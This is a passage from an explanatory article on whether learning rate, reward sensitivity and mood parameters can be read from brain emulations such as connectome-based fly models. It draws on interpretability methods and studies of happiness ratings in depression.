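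Despite this simplicity, the model predicts a fly's immediate responses well. Shiu and colleagues activated the model's taste and touch neurons and predicted which other neurons would respond, and which would make the fly feed or groom. Of the 164 predictions they tested, 91% agreed with experiments on real flies, or 84% excluding one large experiment in which most of the neurons had no effect. Sugar activated the motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis in every simulation with the real connection strengths, but in only one of 100 with shuffled strengths.

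The model did worse with neurons that work through neuromodulation. It also leaves out internal states such as hunger, which in real flies acts mainly on sugar-sensing neurons. A change in reward sensitivity might well appear in those same neurons.

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected this model to a simulated body with 87 joints. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how the fly walks towards food, stops to groom off virtual dust and then eats. Every 15 milliseconds, the activity of a few of the brain's output neurons adjusts the controllers that move the body. The company chose the links between brain and body by hand, and used walking controllers that had learned to imitate real flies. Signals from the simulated eyes enter the brain but barely affect what the fly does. Eon Systems acknowledges that internal state, plasticity, learning and hormonal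 changes are largely missing.

Newer connectomes include the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so researchers can follow signals from the brain to the neurons that move the legs. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced one in September 2026, a complete map of a male fly's central nervous system with about 166,700 neurons. Enthusiasts soon posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games, and at least one person online worried that this was torture. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) found that most of the demonstrations with traceable code did not run a full loop from the senses to movement. The Beat Saber fly, for example, had learned a single music track and made little use of what it saw.

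A stricter test came in October. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, built a network of 172,433 neurons from a female fly's connectome and kept the values that Shiu and colleagues used. They linked it to a body through fixed rules, without training. The fly reached 95% of 32 odour sources, most of them behind walls. When the researchers shuffled which neurons connected to which but kept each neuron's number of connections, the fly reached only 18%. The wiring matters, but it isn't enough for everything a fly does. *The cyborg fly* (2026) reports that reflexes work in models of this kind, but coordinated movement still needs engineered substitutes.

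### Which parameters these models have

Synapses never change in the model by Shiu and colleagues or in the embodied version. Experience can't change what the simulated fly expects, so it has no learning rate. An observer who applied the learning equation would get an α of zero and might mistake this for extreme anhedonia, but α would be zero only because the developers left learning out.

The prediction-error gain is missing too, although the wiring includes the fly's dopamine neurons. Minnick and colleagues treat dopamine as an ordinary excitatory signal. A spike from a dopamine neuron briefly excites its targets without changing the strength of their synapses, so there is no effect on learning for a gain to scale. The neurons are also silent unless stimulated. A mammal's brain modelled this way could not signal disappointment through a dip in dopamine firing, because the baseline firing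 rate would already be zero.

These models contain something like reward sensitivity, namely how strongly a taste of sugar activates the neurons that control feeding. But Shiu and colleagues chose the strength per synapse so that sugar would activate the proboscis motor neuron, so the response is partly a result of tuning, although changing the strength by 30% made little difference. The response also can't vary with mood, because nothing in the model can lastingly raise or lower it. The slowest process in each model neuron has a time constant of 20 milliseconds.

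### Learning added by hand

Minnick and colleagues also tested what happens when the fly can learn. They added a rule for the synapses between Kenyon cells, which respond to odours, and some of the mushroom body's output neurons:

1. When a Kenyon cell fires, its synapses become eligible to change, and this eligibility fades over a few hundred milliseconds.
2. The researchers switch on a reinforcement signal, which stands in for the dopamine that a punishment would release.
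3. While the signal is on, each eligible synapse accumulates a weakening equal to the learning rate, times its eligibility, times the number of spikes from the output neuron.
4. At the end of the training episode, the program subtracts the total from the strength of the synapse.

Before training, all 20 simulated flies reached the source of an odour. After six episodes in which the odour came with reinforcement, none did.

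This model has a learning rate, but the researchers set it to 0.02, so a perfect readout would return 0.02 whatever state the fly was in. They also could not have worked out the right value from this kind of behaviour. They tried eleven learning rates, and all those from 0.0001 to 0.08, an 800-fold range, left the fly with almost the same aversion to the odour.

The emulation still has no prediction error for a gain to scale, because the reinforcement signal is on or off regardless of what the fly expects. Minnick and colleagues suggest that a later version could generate the signal from the network's own dopamine neurons.

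The closest thing to an affective reading in this model is what the researchers call valence, the activity of output neurons that promote approach minus that of output neurons that promote avoidance, on a fixed scale. Training lowered it from 1.41 to −0.33. It measures how attractive one odour is, not mood, and it depends on which neurons are counted on each side. When they kept the same learning rule but added up the activity of all the output neurons, all 20 trained flies still went to the odour. The same kind of change in the synapses could therefore look like a strong aversion or have no visible effect, depending on how the output neurons' activity is combined.

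The model also produced avoidance that a keeper might have mistaken for a general loss of interest in rewards after bad experiences. With the published values, the simulated flies came to avoid the odour even if the reinforcement had arrived without it. This happened because about two thirds of the Kenyon cells fired with or without an odour, so the reinforcement weakened their synapses either way. In a real fly, only 5–10% of these cells respond to an odour. The researchers cut the output of one class of neurons to 15% of its original strength, which brought the response to odours into a realistic range. Reinforcement alone then no longer made the flies avoid the odour.

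### Values the wiring leaves open

A connectome shows how many synapses join two neurons. Mineault explains that it does not show how strong each synapse is, how long its signals take or what electrical properties the neurons have. It also does not show how much a given amount of dopamine would change a synapse, so it does not determine the learning rate.

*Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) develops a theory of whether wiring constrains a brain so tightly that these details hardly matter. Beiran's talk on this work, *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, describes a "teacher" network that stands for the real brain and a "student" trained to reproduce its activity. The two have the same wiring but different biophysical properties. The wiring was often not enough to determine the activity,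 but recordings from a small subset of neurons could make up for this.

A student could reproduce every spike and still have the wrong parameters. Suppose someone doubled the strength of every synapse in the fly model, including those that carry sensory input, and also doubled the voltage rise needed to fire a spike, from 7 to 14 millivolts. Every neuron would still fire at exactly the same moments, so no recording of spikes could distinguish the two versions. Similarly, higher reward sensitivity combined with lower choice consistency can produce the same choices in a person. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend stimulating or silencing particular neurons and measuring the effects, because passive recordings often cannot determine a model's parameters.

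This is a serious problem for reading mood. Suppose developers emulate an anhedonic mouse's brain from its wiring alone. If they fill in the missing values with averages from healthy mice, the parameters will look normal however anhedonic the mouse was. If they fit the values to the mouse's own choices, the readout will return those fitted parameters, with the noise and trade-offs that direct access was supposed to remove. The readout can add information only if it depends on something they measured in that mouse's brain, such as how its dopamine neurons responded to rewards of different sizes.

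One way to check is to alter the measured data and see whether the reading changes. When Minnick and colleagues shuffled the wiring, valence fell from 1.41 to 0.11. Their learning rate would fail this test because it would be 0.02 with any wiring.

### Why lifelike behaviour is weak evidence

An emulation's realistic behavior does not prove that its developers chose roughly the right values, as a study known as the "digital sphinx" shows. The Transmitter reports that Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, released the study two weeks after Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. Brunton's team connected a simulation of the wiring of a nematode worm, which has about 300 neurons and no legs, to the body of a virtual fly. The researchers then trained an interface to turn the worm's neural activity into movements like those of real flies, and the body walked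 like a fly.

The interface must have supplied most of the skill, because a worm's nervous system contains no instructions for walking on six legs. The wiring in Eon's fly may still contribute something, but a video of realistic walking can't show how much.

Minnick and colleagues did not use a trained interface, but their experiments show a similar problem. When they disabled the mushroom body, the fly kept walking but reached none of three odour sources in any of 20 runs. They then fixed the valence at 1.44, close to its normal value, and the fly reached all three sources in every run. An observer would have seen the fly seek food as eagerly as ever, although its brain was no longer evaluating whether the odour was worth approaching.

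## Methods for reading a parameter from a running emulation

Researchers could try to read a learning parameter from an emulation in four ways. They have tried all four on artificial systems whose internals are fully visible.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting choices | Choices and rewards | Learning speed (αg) and the product βρ | Different internals can produce the same choices |
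| Regression | Recorded activity, plus δ and Q from a fitted model | How steeply activity changes with δ and Q | Activity can follow δ for unrelated reasons |
| Perturbation | A change to one part of the emulation | The resulting change in learning or choice | The effect may be indirect or artificial |
| Swapping internal states | Two runs, and a mapping from activity to the model's variables | The share of swaps that have the predicted effect | A flexible mapping can succeed where the variable does not exist |

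### Fitting choices over many trials

The simplest method is to fit a learning model to the emulation's choices, as researchers already do with people, without using the internals. Researchers could repeat a task many times from a saved state, which would give them enough choices to fit more flexible models. Those models can show whether the usual parameters describe the learner at all.

In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) fitted small networks, often with one to four units, to the choices of monkeys, rats, mice and people. Each network takes in the last choice and its outcome, updates its units and gives a probability for the next choice. The networks predicted choices better than over 30 standard models, though sometimes only modestly. On simulated learners, they did as well as the model that had generated the choices.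 A network with one or two units has 40 to 80 adjustable weights, compared with two to ten parameters in a standard learning model, so it needs more data. The networks predicted better than the standard models only with 500 to 3,000 trials per animal. In one task, first training a large network on all the animals together reduced the number needed to 350.

These networks are small enough for researchers to plot how each outcome changes the learner's preference. Let L be the log odds of choosing option A, which in the softmax rule equals β(Q_A − Q_B). If the learner chooses A and gets a reward, the update rule gives

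ΔL = α(βρ − βQ_B − L)

For a fixed Q_B, a graph of ΔL against L is a straight line with a slope of −α. The network fitted to one monkey's choices produced curves instead, which suggests that the monkey's learning rate depended on how strongly it already preferred one option. After an unrewarded choice, the value of the chosen option drifted towards the value of the other option, not towards zero as the standard model predicts. A single α fitted to this monkey would be an average over many rates. If an emulation of the monkey's brain learned the same way, an accurate readout of its learning rate would be a curve.

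However many choices researchers collected, they would still learn only the product βρ, because of the trade-off between the two.

### Regressing activity on prediction errors

The second method uses recordings from inside the emulation. Researchers fit a learning model to its choices, calculate δ and Q for every trial, and find the coefficients that best predict a neuron's activity:

activity = a + bδ + cQ + noise

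In a dopamine neuron, b may be the prediction-error gain. Any mistake in the fitted model will affect δ and Q, and therefore b.

A high correlation with δ can also be misleading. Once the learner's expectation for an option has settled, δ rises and falls exactly with the reward, so a neuron that responds to reward but not to expectation would correlate perfectly with δ. Researchers therefore need to vary what the emulation expects and enter reward and expectation into the regression as separate terms. The activity of a prediction-error neuron should increase with reward and decrease with expectation.

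Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested this kind of analysis on a chip that engineers already understand, which was used in the Apple I computer and an early Atari games console. They simulated the chip from a complete map of its 3,510 transistors and treated starting up each of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as a "behaviour". The switching rates of a few transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen, much as a neuron in the visual system might, but none of the five transistors they examined had a direct role in setting the brightness. The correlation probably arose because both the transistors' activity and the picture differed between stages of the game. Similarly, an emulated neuron could follow reward because its activity changes with licking and the mouse licks more on rewarded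 trials.

Researchers have also found something like a prediction error in a language model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3 70B play a game in which it chose left or right twice to reach a reward. It played 30 rounds at a time and often found the best route. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-describe a model's activity as a set of features, few of them active at once. One feature's activity correlated at 0.58 with the prediction errors of a learning model fitted to Llama's choices, and it jumped when the rewards or the routes changed unexpectedly.

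That correlation accounts for about a third of the variation, and it is probably somewhat inflated because the researchers searched all 80 layers and picked the best match. A separate experiment raises a bigger problem for reading mood. Llama was given a long sequence of names generated by a random walk around a network of places, with no rewards, and it still had a feature that tracked errors in predicting which places were likely to come up later (r = 0.60). A signal that looks like δ in an emulation may therefore have nothing to do with reward. Researchers could check by changing how rewarding an event is while keeping it equally predictable.

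### Perturbing the system

Researchers can test whether a signal affects behavior by changing it. When Demircan and colleagues switched off the prediction-error feature in the first game, Llama did worse and its choices looked less like those of a reward learner. Its choices did not become less typical of a reward learner when they instead switched off the feature in the same layer that correlated least with prediction errors. In a third task, Llama had to predict the moves of a simulated agent looking for a goal on a grid. Its predictions got clearly worse when four prediction-error features were switched off, but switching off four unrelated features had very little effect.

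These features evidently help Llama learn from reward. The experiments do not show that Llama calculates δ by subtracting an expectation from a reward, and Demircan and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know which circuits produce the signal. A tougher control would have switched off features that were just as active as the prediction-error features but unrelated to errors.

Llama learned all this while its weights, the counterpart of synaptic strengths, stayed fixed. It tracked past rewards in its activity as it processed the text of the game. If part of an animal's learning works this way, researchers who looked for the learning rate only in an emulation's synapses would underestimate it.

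Removing components can be very misleading when the behaviour is complicated. Jonas and Kording removed the chip's transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 were each needed for only one or two of the games. These transistors help with basic operations, such as adding two numbers, that only some of the games happened to need, so it would be a mistake to call any of them a Donkey Kong transistor. Likewise, if silencing a neuron stops an emulated mouse from drinking sugar water, the neuron might represent the value of sugar, or it might just move the tongue.

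The chip is a harsh test in some ways. Jonas and Kording caution against generalising from processors to brains, and they think removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. They also tried to discover how the chip works without starting from a particular theory, and note that a correct theory would be fairly easy to test. Reading a parameter is easier because researchers start with a specific model and can use a simple task.

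Small, graded changes are also more informative than removal. A 10% stronger dopamine response to prediction errors should speed up learning by about 10%, whereas a 10% rise in reward sensitivity should strengthen settled preferences. The changes need to stay within the normal range. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) discusses the risk that an intervention will push a network into states it would not normally enter. Coddington and colleagues encountered a similar problem in mice, where much stronger stimulation of dopamine neurons reversed the effect of moderate stimulation.

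### Swapping internal states between runs

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, begin by imagining that scientists could record and alter everything in a brain. They ask what it would then take to show that the brain carries out a particular computation. Their answer uses causal abstraction, a theory set out at length in *Causal Abstraction* (2023). A detailed system L implements a simple model H if the two respond in the same way to matching interventions:

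τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here i is an intervention on the detailed system, such as setting the activity of some neurons, and ω(i) is the matching intervention on the simple model, such as setting δ to −0.8. The function τ translates the state of the detailed system into values of the simple model's variables. The equation means that researchers should get the same answer whether they intervene on the detailed system and translate the result, or translate the intervention and run the simple model.

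The usual test is an interchange intervention, which copies part of the internal state from one run into another. Suppose an emulated mouse follows the standard learning rule with ρ = 1 and α = 0.2. In the first run it expects 0.3 from a lever and receives a reward of 1. The prediction error is 0.7, so the mouse's expectation rises to 0.44. In the second run it expects 0.8 and receives nothing, which gives an error of −0.8. The researchers repeat the first run, but when the reward arrives they replace the activity of the supposed prediction-error neurons with the activity of the same neurons from the second run.

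If these neurons carry δ, the mouse's expectation should fall to 0.3 + 0.2 × (−0.8), or 0.14. If they signal only whether a reward arrived, the swap has the same effect as withholding the reward, and the expectation should fall only to 0.3 + 0.2 × (−0.3), or 0.24. The researchers can distinguish these cases by offering the mouse a choice between the lever and an alternative it values at 0.3. With a β of 3, the mouse should choose the lever 60% of the time without the swap, 38% of the time if the neurons carry δ, and 46% of the time if they carry only reward.

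After many such swaps, the researchers calculate the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps that had the predicted effect. If they do not know which neurons to swap, they can use distributed alignment search, introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). This method adjusts a mapping from the activity of many neurons to the model's variables until swaps have the effects that the model predicts.

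Geiger and colleagues studied a network that had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects were alike, meaning that both pairs matched or both differed. The obvious method is to decide whether each pair matches and then compare the two answers. The researchers found no set of individual neurons that represented these two intermediate answers. They did find the answers after rotating the space of neural activity, so that each answer corresponded to a combination of neurons.

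Swapping works best for quantities that change from trial to trial, like δ and Q. A parameter such as ρ stays the same throughout a run, so there is nothing to swap between trials. Once researchers have located δ and Q, they can calculate the learning rate by dividing each change in Q by the error that caused it. They could also swap between copies of an emulation saved before and after a period of stress. If they copied the component thought to set ρ from the earlier copy into the later one, a weakened preference for the better option should gradually return to normal as the emulation relearned what each option was worth.

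### An illustrative protocol

The protocol below combines several of these methods. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and nobody has published an experiment like it. The subject is an emulated mouse that has been through a period of stress.

1. Before the stress, teach the mouse that a certain tone always brings one drop of sucrose. Then stop playing the tone.
2. After the stress, save the mouse's state. Deliver one, two, four or eight drops without warning, and restore the saved state before each delivery. Plot the extra spikes from the dopamine neurons against the number of drops and take the slope.
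3. Play the old tone without warning and record the dopamine response.
4. Measure how much the recently active synapses change for each extra dopamine spike. Convert this into a change in expectation by checking how much it alters the activity of neurons that represent value.
5. Fit the learning model to the mouse's choices in a separate task.

Restoring the saved state matters because a mouse that received many rewards would start to expect them, and its gain and learning rate might adjust to their size and timing.

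The slope from step 2 is gρ rather than the gain g alone, because the response to an unexpected reward also depends on ρ. The old tone helps to separate g from ρ. The mouse learned before the stress that the tone was worth 1, and in the simple model a later fall in ρ does not change that expectation. An unexpected tone therefore causes a prediction error of 1 and a dopamine response of g.

Suppose a normal mouse's dopamine neurons fire four extra spikes per drop, and each spike changes the expectation by 0.05. The learning rate fitted to the mouse's choices should then be 4 × 0.05, or 0.2. The last row of the table uses the same task as before, with options that are rewarded 75% and 30% of the time and a β of 3.

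| | Normal | ρ halved | g halved | g halved, synapses compensate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dopamine spikes per unexpected drop | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Dopamine spikes for the old tone | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Change in expectation per spike | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Learning rate predicted from the internals | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Choice of the better option once settled | 79% | 66% | 79% | 79% |

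All three abnormal mice have the same weak dopamine response to sucrose, but only one of them values sucrose less. The mouse in the last column would learn and choose normally.

If the learning rate predicted from the internals matches the rate fitted to the choices, the researchers have probably measured the right neurons and synapses. But a single match could be a coincidence, and it would not be evidence if the developers had tuned the synapses to reproduce the mouse's choices. The evidence would be stronger if the two rates changed together. For instance, the researchers could halve the dopamine released by each spike and check whether the fitted learning rate also halves.

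If the two figures don't match, the mouse may be doing some of its learning elsewhere, perhaps by holding recent outcomes in working memory. The researchers could check this by freezing the synapses and seeing whether it still learns. The choice model could also be wrong, as it would be for a monkey whose learning rate varies with its preferences. In that case, a more flexible model, like the tiny networks, might make the figures agree. If neither explanation works, the dopamine signal may not be a prediction error. Until the researchers knew the cause, they would have no good reason to trust either figure as a measure of the mouse's condition.

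### Separating reward sensitivity from choice consistency

To estimate ρ and β separately, researchers would need to find neurons that represent the value of each option and a later stage that turns those values into a choice. They would then measure how many extra spikes per second the value neurons fire for each drop of sucrose that the mouse has learned to expect. They would also measure how much the log odds of choosing an option rise when they add one spike per second to the neurons that represent its value. They could estimate this increase by repeating the same choice many times from a saved state.

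In this example, the value neurons normally fire ten extra spikes per second for each unit of value.

| | Spikes per expected drop | Change in log odds per spike | Choice of the better option | Spikes for the old tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 0.30 | 79% | 10 |
| ρ halved | 5 | 0.30 | 66% | 10 |
| β halved | 10 | 0.15 | 66% | 10 |
| Neurons fire half as much for the same value | 5 | 0.60 | 79% | 5 |
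| Neurons fire half as much and β halved | 5 | 0.30 | 66% | 5 |

The mouse with a halved ρ and the mouse with a halved β make the same choices, but the first two measurements distinguish them. These measurements are not enough if the neurons' code has changed. The mouse in the last row values sucrose as much as before, but its neurons use fewer spikes to represent the same value and its choices have become more erratic. It looks the same as the mouse with a halved ρ until the researchers play the old tone.

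The tone works only if the memory survives the stress and the mouse does not automatically devalue the tone when it loses interest in sucrose. Well-fed flies do devalue memories of food in a similar way. If the mouse did the same, a fall in ρ would look like a change in the code.

### Can one emulation give several readings?

These methods assume that there is one correct way to match the emulation's activity to the model. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested a similar assumption on networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, had learned XOR, a function that gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The researchers took two sets of logical steps that could compute XOR and looked for places in the network where swaps had exactly the effects each set predicted. They found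 159 perfect mappings, including some for each set.

They also started from the network instead of from a hypothesis. They found 85 parts of it that could each compute XOR alone, and each part had on average more than 500 consistent interpretations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700, and fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one.

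Networks that learned several functions at once had fewer possible explanations, although the decline levelled off after four functions. Brains use the same neurons for many tasks, which might also narrow the possibilities, but nobody can search for these explanations in a network close to the size of a brain.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved a more general result. With no limit on the mapping's complexity, and under fairly mild conditions, researchers can map any algorithm perfectly onto any network that solves the task. One condition is that every layer keeps all the information about the input. A complicated enough mapping can then recover the input and set whatever internal state makes the network give the desired answer, so the mapping performs the computation that researchers would credit to the network.

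"The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma" reports an experiment on language models with random, untrained weights. The models could not read about one person giving something to another and name the recipient. Yet a flexible non-linear mapping matched their internal activations to an algorithm that does this task, and swapping the mapped values between inputs had the effect the algorithm predicted 100% of the time. With a mapping this flexible, researchers could find "reward sensitivity" in an emulation that has no such parameter.

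### Restricting the mapping

An obvious solution is to allow only simple mappings, such as rotations or other linear functions. This helped in the experiments by Sutter and colleagues, where linear mappings came close to perfect accuracy only in a fully trained model. But some networks do not store information linearly. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) studies networks that memorise a list of symbols. As Geiger and colleagues explain, these networks encode a symbol's position in the list by the size of the activity pattern, so a linear mapping would miss the position.

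Even linear mappings can find variables that a network does not use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B for a "carry" variable, which would track whether the units add up to more than nine when the model adds two-digit numbers. The search used a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of two dimensions. Swapping values along these dimensions changed the answer by ten, as swapping a carry should. But removing them from the model only reduced its accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%. The two dimensions therefore seemed almost unnecessary for addition, although language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

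The mapping had joined two unrelated directions in the model's activity. One happened to separate sums that need a carry from sums that do not, and the other happened to shift the answer by ten. The same could happen in an emulated mouse. One pattern of activity might distinguish sucrose from water by taste, and a separate pattern might drive licking. A mapping that linked the two would pass a swap test as the "value of sucrose", even if the mouse never used the first pattern to control the second. Researchers should therefore also check that removing the supposed variable changes behaviour, and that sucrose naturally moves activity in the direction that increases licking.

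An emulation has an advantage over a language model here because anatomy gives researchers independent reasons to look in particular places. In the protocol above, they choose the dopamine neurons in advance and fit a straight line to their responses, which leaves much less room for a spurious match than searching through every neuron. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between a system and a model under every intervention doesn't necessarily show where in the system each variable is, and anatomy helps with this problem too.

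### Predicting new interventions

The second reply is to judge a mapping by how well it predicts cases not used to build it. Geiger and colleagues are willing to accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that researchers can map onto it, but they deny that every such algorithm explains what the network does. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes match and whether two faces match, and can compare the answers. If the child has learned a general method, they should also succeed with pairs of arrows, and an explanation that fits only shapes and faces does not capture what they know.

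In the experiments with untrained language models, Sutter and colleagues exposed some of the false mappings by building them with one set of names and testing them with another, which gave low accuracy. Researchers with an emulation could build a mapping using sucrose and one set of odds, then, without changing it, test its predictions with different odds, other rewards and altered dopamine release.

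Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view on which it does not matter if several explanations are valid, as long as each one lets people predict and control the system. That may be enough for engineering, but not for finding out how an emulation feels. Low ρ and low β, for example, predict the same choices but mean different things for the mouse. Testing on new cases will help only if the rival readings predict different results, so researchers would have to look for interventions, like the old tone, for which the predictions differ.

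## How the parameters relate to mood

Even an exact reading of an emulation's reward sensitivity, learning rate or prediction-error gain would indicate low mood only if those quantities change with mood. The most direct evidence comes from studies in which people rate their happiness while they gamble. Researchers can check whether prediction errors affect the ratings, and whether the effect is smaller in people with depression.

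### The happiness equation

Rutledge, Moutoussis and colleagues (2017), in *Association of Neural and Emotional Impacts of Reward Prediction Errors*, had people choose repeatedly between a safe amount of money and a gamble with two possible outcomes. After every two or three choices, participants moved a cursor along a line to show how happy they were at that moment. The researchers fitted this equation to each person's ratings:

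Happiness(t) = w0 + w_CR Σ γ^(t−j) CR_j + w_EV Σ γ^(t−j) EV_j + w_RPE Σ γ^(t−j) RPE_j

Each sum runs over all the trials j up to the present one, t. The terms are:

- w0, baseline mood. This is a constant, left over once the equation has accounted for recent events.
- CR, certain reward. This is the safe amount if the person took it, and zero otherwise.
- EV, expected value. This is the average payout of the gamble if the person took it, and zero otherwise.
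- RPE, reward prediction error. This is the outcome of the gamble minus its expected value.
- γ, the forgetting factor, which lies between 0 and 1. The effect of an event shrinks by this factor with every trial that passes.
- w_CR, w_EV and w_RPE, the weights that set how strongly each kind of event moves happiness.

Suppose someone rates her happiness from 0 to 100, and her parameters (invented for this example) are w0 = 50, w_EV = 4 per pound, w_RPE = 8 per pound and γ = 0.6. She takes a gamble with an even chance of £2 or nothing, which has an expected value of £1. If she wins, the prediction error is +£1 and her happiness is 50 + 4 + 8, or 62. If she loses, the prediction error is −£1 and her happiness is 50 + 4 − 8, or 46. Five trials later, less than a tenth of either effect remains.

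Her average over wins and losses is 54. If w_RPE halved, a win would take her to 58 and a loss to 50, and the average would still be 54. Prediction errors cancel out over time when people know the odds, so w_RPE sets the size of the swings in happiness, not its average level. A low w_RPE therefore describes flat mood rather than low mood. Anything that keeps a person's ratings down for the whole session, as weeks of depression might, mainly lowers w0.

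The balance between the weights matters too. Since the prediction error is the outcome minus the expected value, the two gamble terms for a single trial add up to

w_RPE × outcome − (w_RPE − w_EV) × expected value

If w_RPE is the larger weight, as it usually is, higher expectations make the same outcome feel worse. If the weights are equal, mood depends only on the outcome.

### Three kinds of sensitivity to prediction errors

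"Sensitivity to prediction errors" can mean any of three quantities, and a change in one need not involve the others.

| Quantity | What it scales | Where the estimate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate (α) | The change in what a person expects | Choices |
| Prediction-error gain (g) | The error signal in the brain | Brain imaging or recordings |
| Mood weight (w_RPE) | The change in how happy a person says they are | Happiness ratings |

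*Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (Blain and Rutledge, 2020) provides the clearest evidence that α and the mood weight are separate. In the study, 75 people bet on races between two cars. In one task the same car was always the better bet, and in the other the better car changed every 20 races. People learned about three times as fast in the changeable task (an average α of 0.47 against 0.16), but prediction errors moved their happiness slightly less (a weight of 1.14 against 1.32). Learning rate and mood weight were also uncorrelated across people.

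Prediction errors can affect mood without any learning. In the gambling task used by Rutledge and colleagues, participants could see the odds and had nothing to learn, but surprises still changed their mood ratings. A keeper who found a normal learning rate in an emulation would therefore know little about how strongly surprises affect its mood.

### Normal responses and a lower baseline

Rutledge and colleagues expected depression to weaken both the brain's prediction-error signal and its effect on happiness. To measure the signal, they scanned 32 people with moderate depression and 20 healthy people. Participants chose between lotteries with visible odds, and both groups picked the better lottery about 97% of the time.

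Activity in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, followed prediction errors in both groups. The signal was, if anything, slightly stronger in the depressed group. The test statistic implies a 95% interval for the difference from roughly 0.3 standard deviations weaker to 0.8 stronger, so a reduction as large as the 0.77 standard deviations that Kumar and colleagues found in the right striatum is unlikely in this study. People with more anhedonia did not have a weaker signal either.

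The two results may differ because Kumar and colleagues used a learning task, in which the signal can look weak merely because patients don't learn the way the researchers' model assumes. Medication may also explain the difference, since Kumar and colleagues scanned only unmedicated patients, while 23 of the 32 patients here were taking antidepressants. Patients on and off medication here had similar signals, but only nine were off it.

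The happiness ratings came from two samples. In the laboratory, 54 depressed people (including those from the scanning study) and the same 20 healthy people each made 160 choices and 66 ratings. On a smartphone app, 1,833 people each made 30 choices and 12 ratings, and filled in the Beck Depression Inventory, a standard questionnaire.

| | Laboratory (74 people) | Smartphone (1,833 people) |
|---|---|---|
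| Correlation of w_RPE with severity of depression | −0.13, not significant | +0.05, p = 0.01 |
| Correlation of w0 with severity of depression | −0.54 | −0.30 |

Surprises changed depressed people's happiness about as much as anyone else's, but their baseline happiness (w0) was different. The smartphone result for w0 held among people who had never taken antidepressants, and after correction for age, sex and education.

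The laboratory correlation of −0.54 probably overstates the link, because the sample combined clearly depressed people with people who had almost no symptoms. Correlations across two such extreme groups are usually stronger than in the general population. The smartphone figure is a better guide, with w0 accounting for about 9% of the variation in severity.

Some link between w0 and depression is also expected because both are measured largely from people's own accounts of how they feel. Somebody who reports misery on a questionnaire will tend to report less happiness on a slider. In the laboratory sample, w0 had a similar correlation (−0.50) with the Hamilton scale, which a clinician scores after an interview. This only partly addresses the problem, because the clinician also relies mostly on what the patient says.

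The parameter w0 is not specific to anhedonia either. In the smartphone sample, it correlated at −0.25 with the anhedonia questions and −0.30 with the rest of the questionnaire. The anhedonia questions had no significant link to w_RPE.

### Separating depression from anxiety

Nine years later, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics*, found a lower w_RPE after all. They suspected that anxiety had hidden the effect. Depressed people are often anxious, and in their data depression and anxiety scores correlated at 0.75. If depression dampens reactions to surprise and anxiety heightens them, a study that does not separate the two might find no effect.

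They gave several questionnaires to 901 people and used the answers to 128 items to divide symptoms into three unrelated factors:

- General distress, which depression and anxiety share.
- A depression-specific factor, which mainly reflects a lack of pleasure and positive feeling.
- An anxiety-specific factor, which reflects the anxious symptoms left once general distress has been taken out.

Another 1,026 people, in one laboratory sample and two online samples, filled in the same questionnaires and did a gambling task with 90 choices. The researchers added a term for gradual drift to the happiness equation before fitting it, because people's happiness tends to change during such tasks whatever happens in them.

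People with more depression-specific symptoms had a lower w_RPE in all three samples. The pooled result corresponds to a correlation of about −0.16. The same association appeared in a separate group of 116 patients with depression, anxiety or bipolar disorder (r = −0.216, p = 0.02). These patients were 16 years old on average, so the result may not apply to adults.

General distress correlated negatively with w0, at roughly −0.2 in both the 1,026 people and the patients. The two specific factors also had small but significant correlations with w0 among the 1,026 people (−0.12 for depression and −0.14 for anxiety), but neither was significant in the patients. Wang and colleagues conclude that w0 reflects general distress and neither specific factor, though the correlations in the 1,026 people make this less clear-cut.

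If this analysis is right, anhedonia and low mood correspond to different terms in the equation. Anhedonia mainly lowers w_RPE and makes happiness vary less, while distress lowers w0 and makes people less happy throughout. Even a perfect measure of anhedonia could therefore miss misery in an emulation that still responded normally to good news.

### Whether the two results agree

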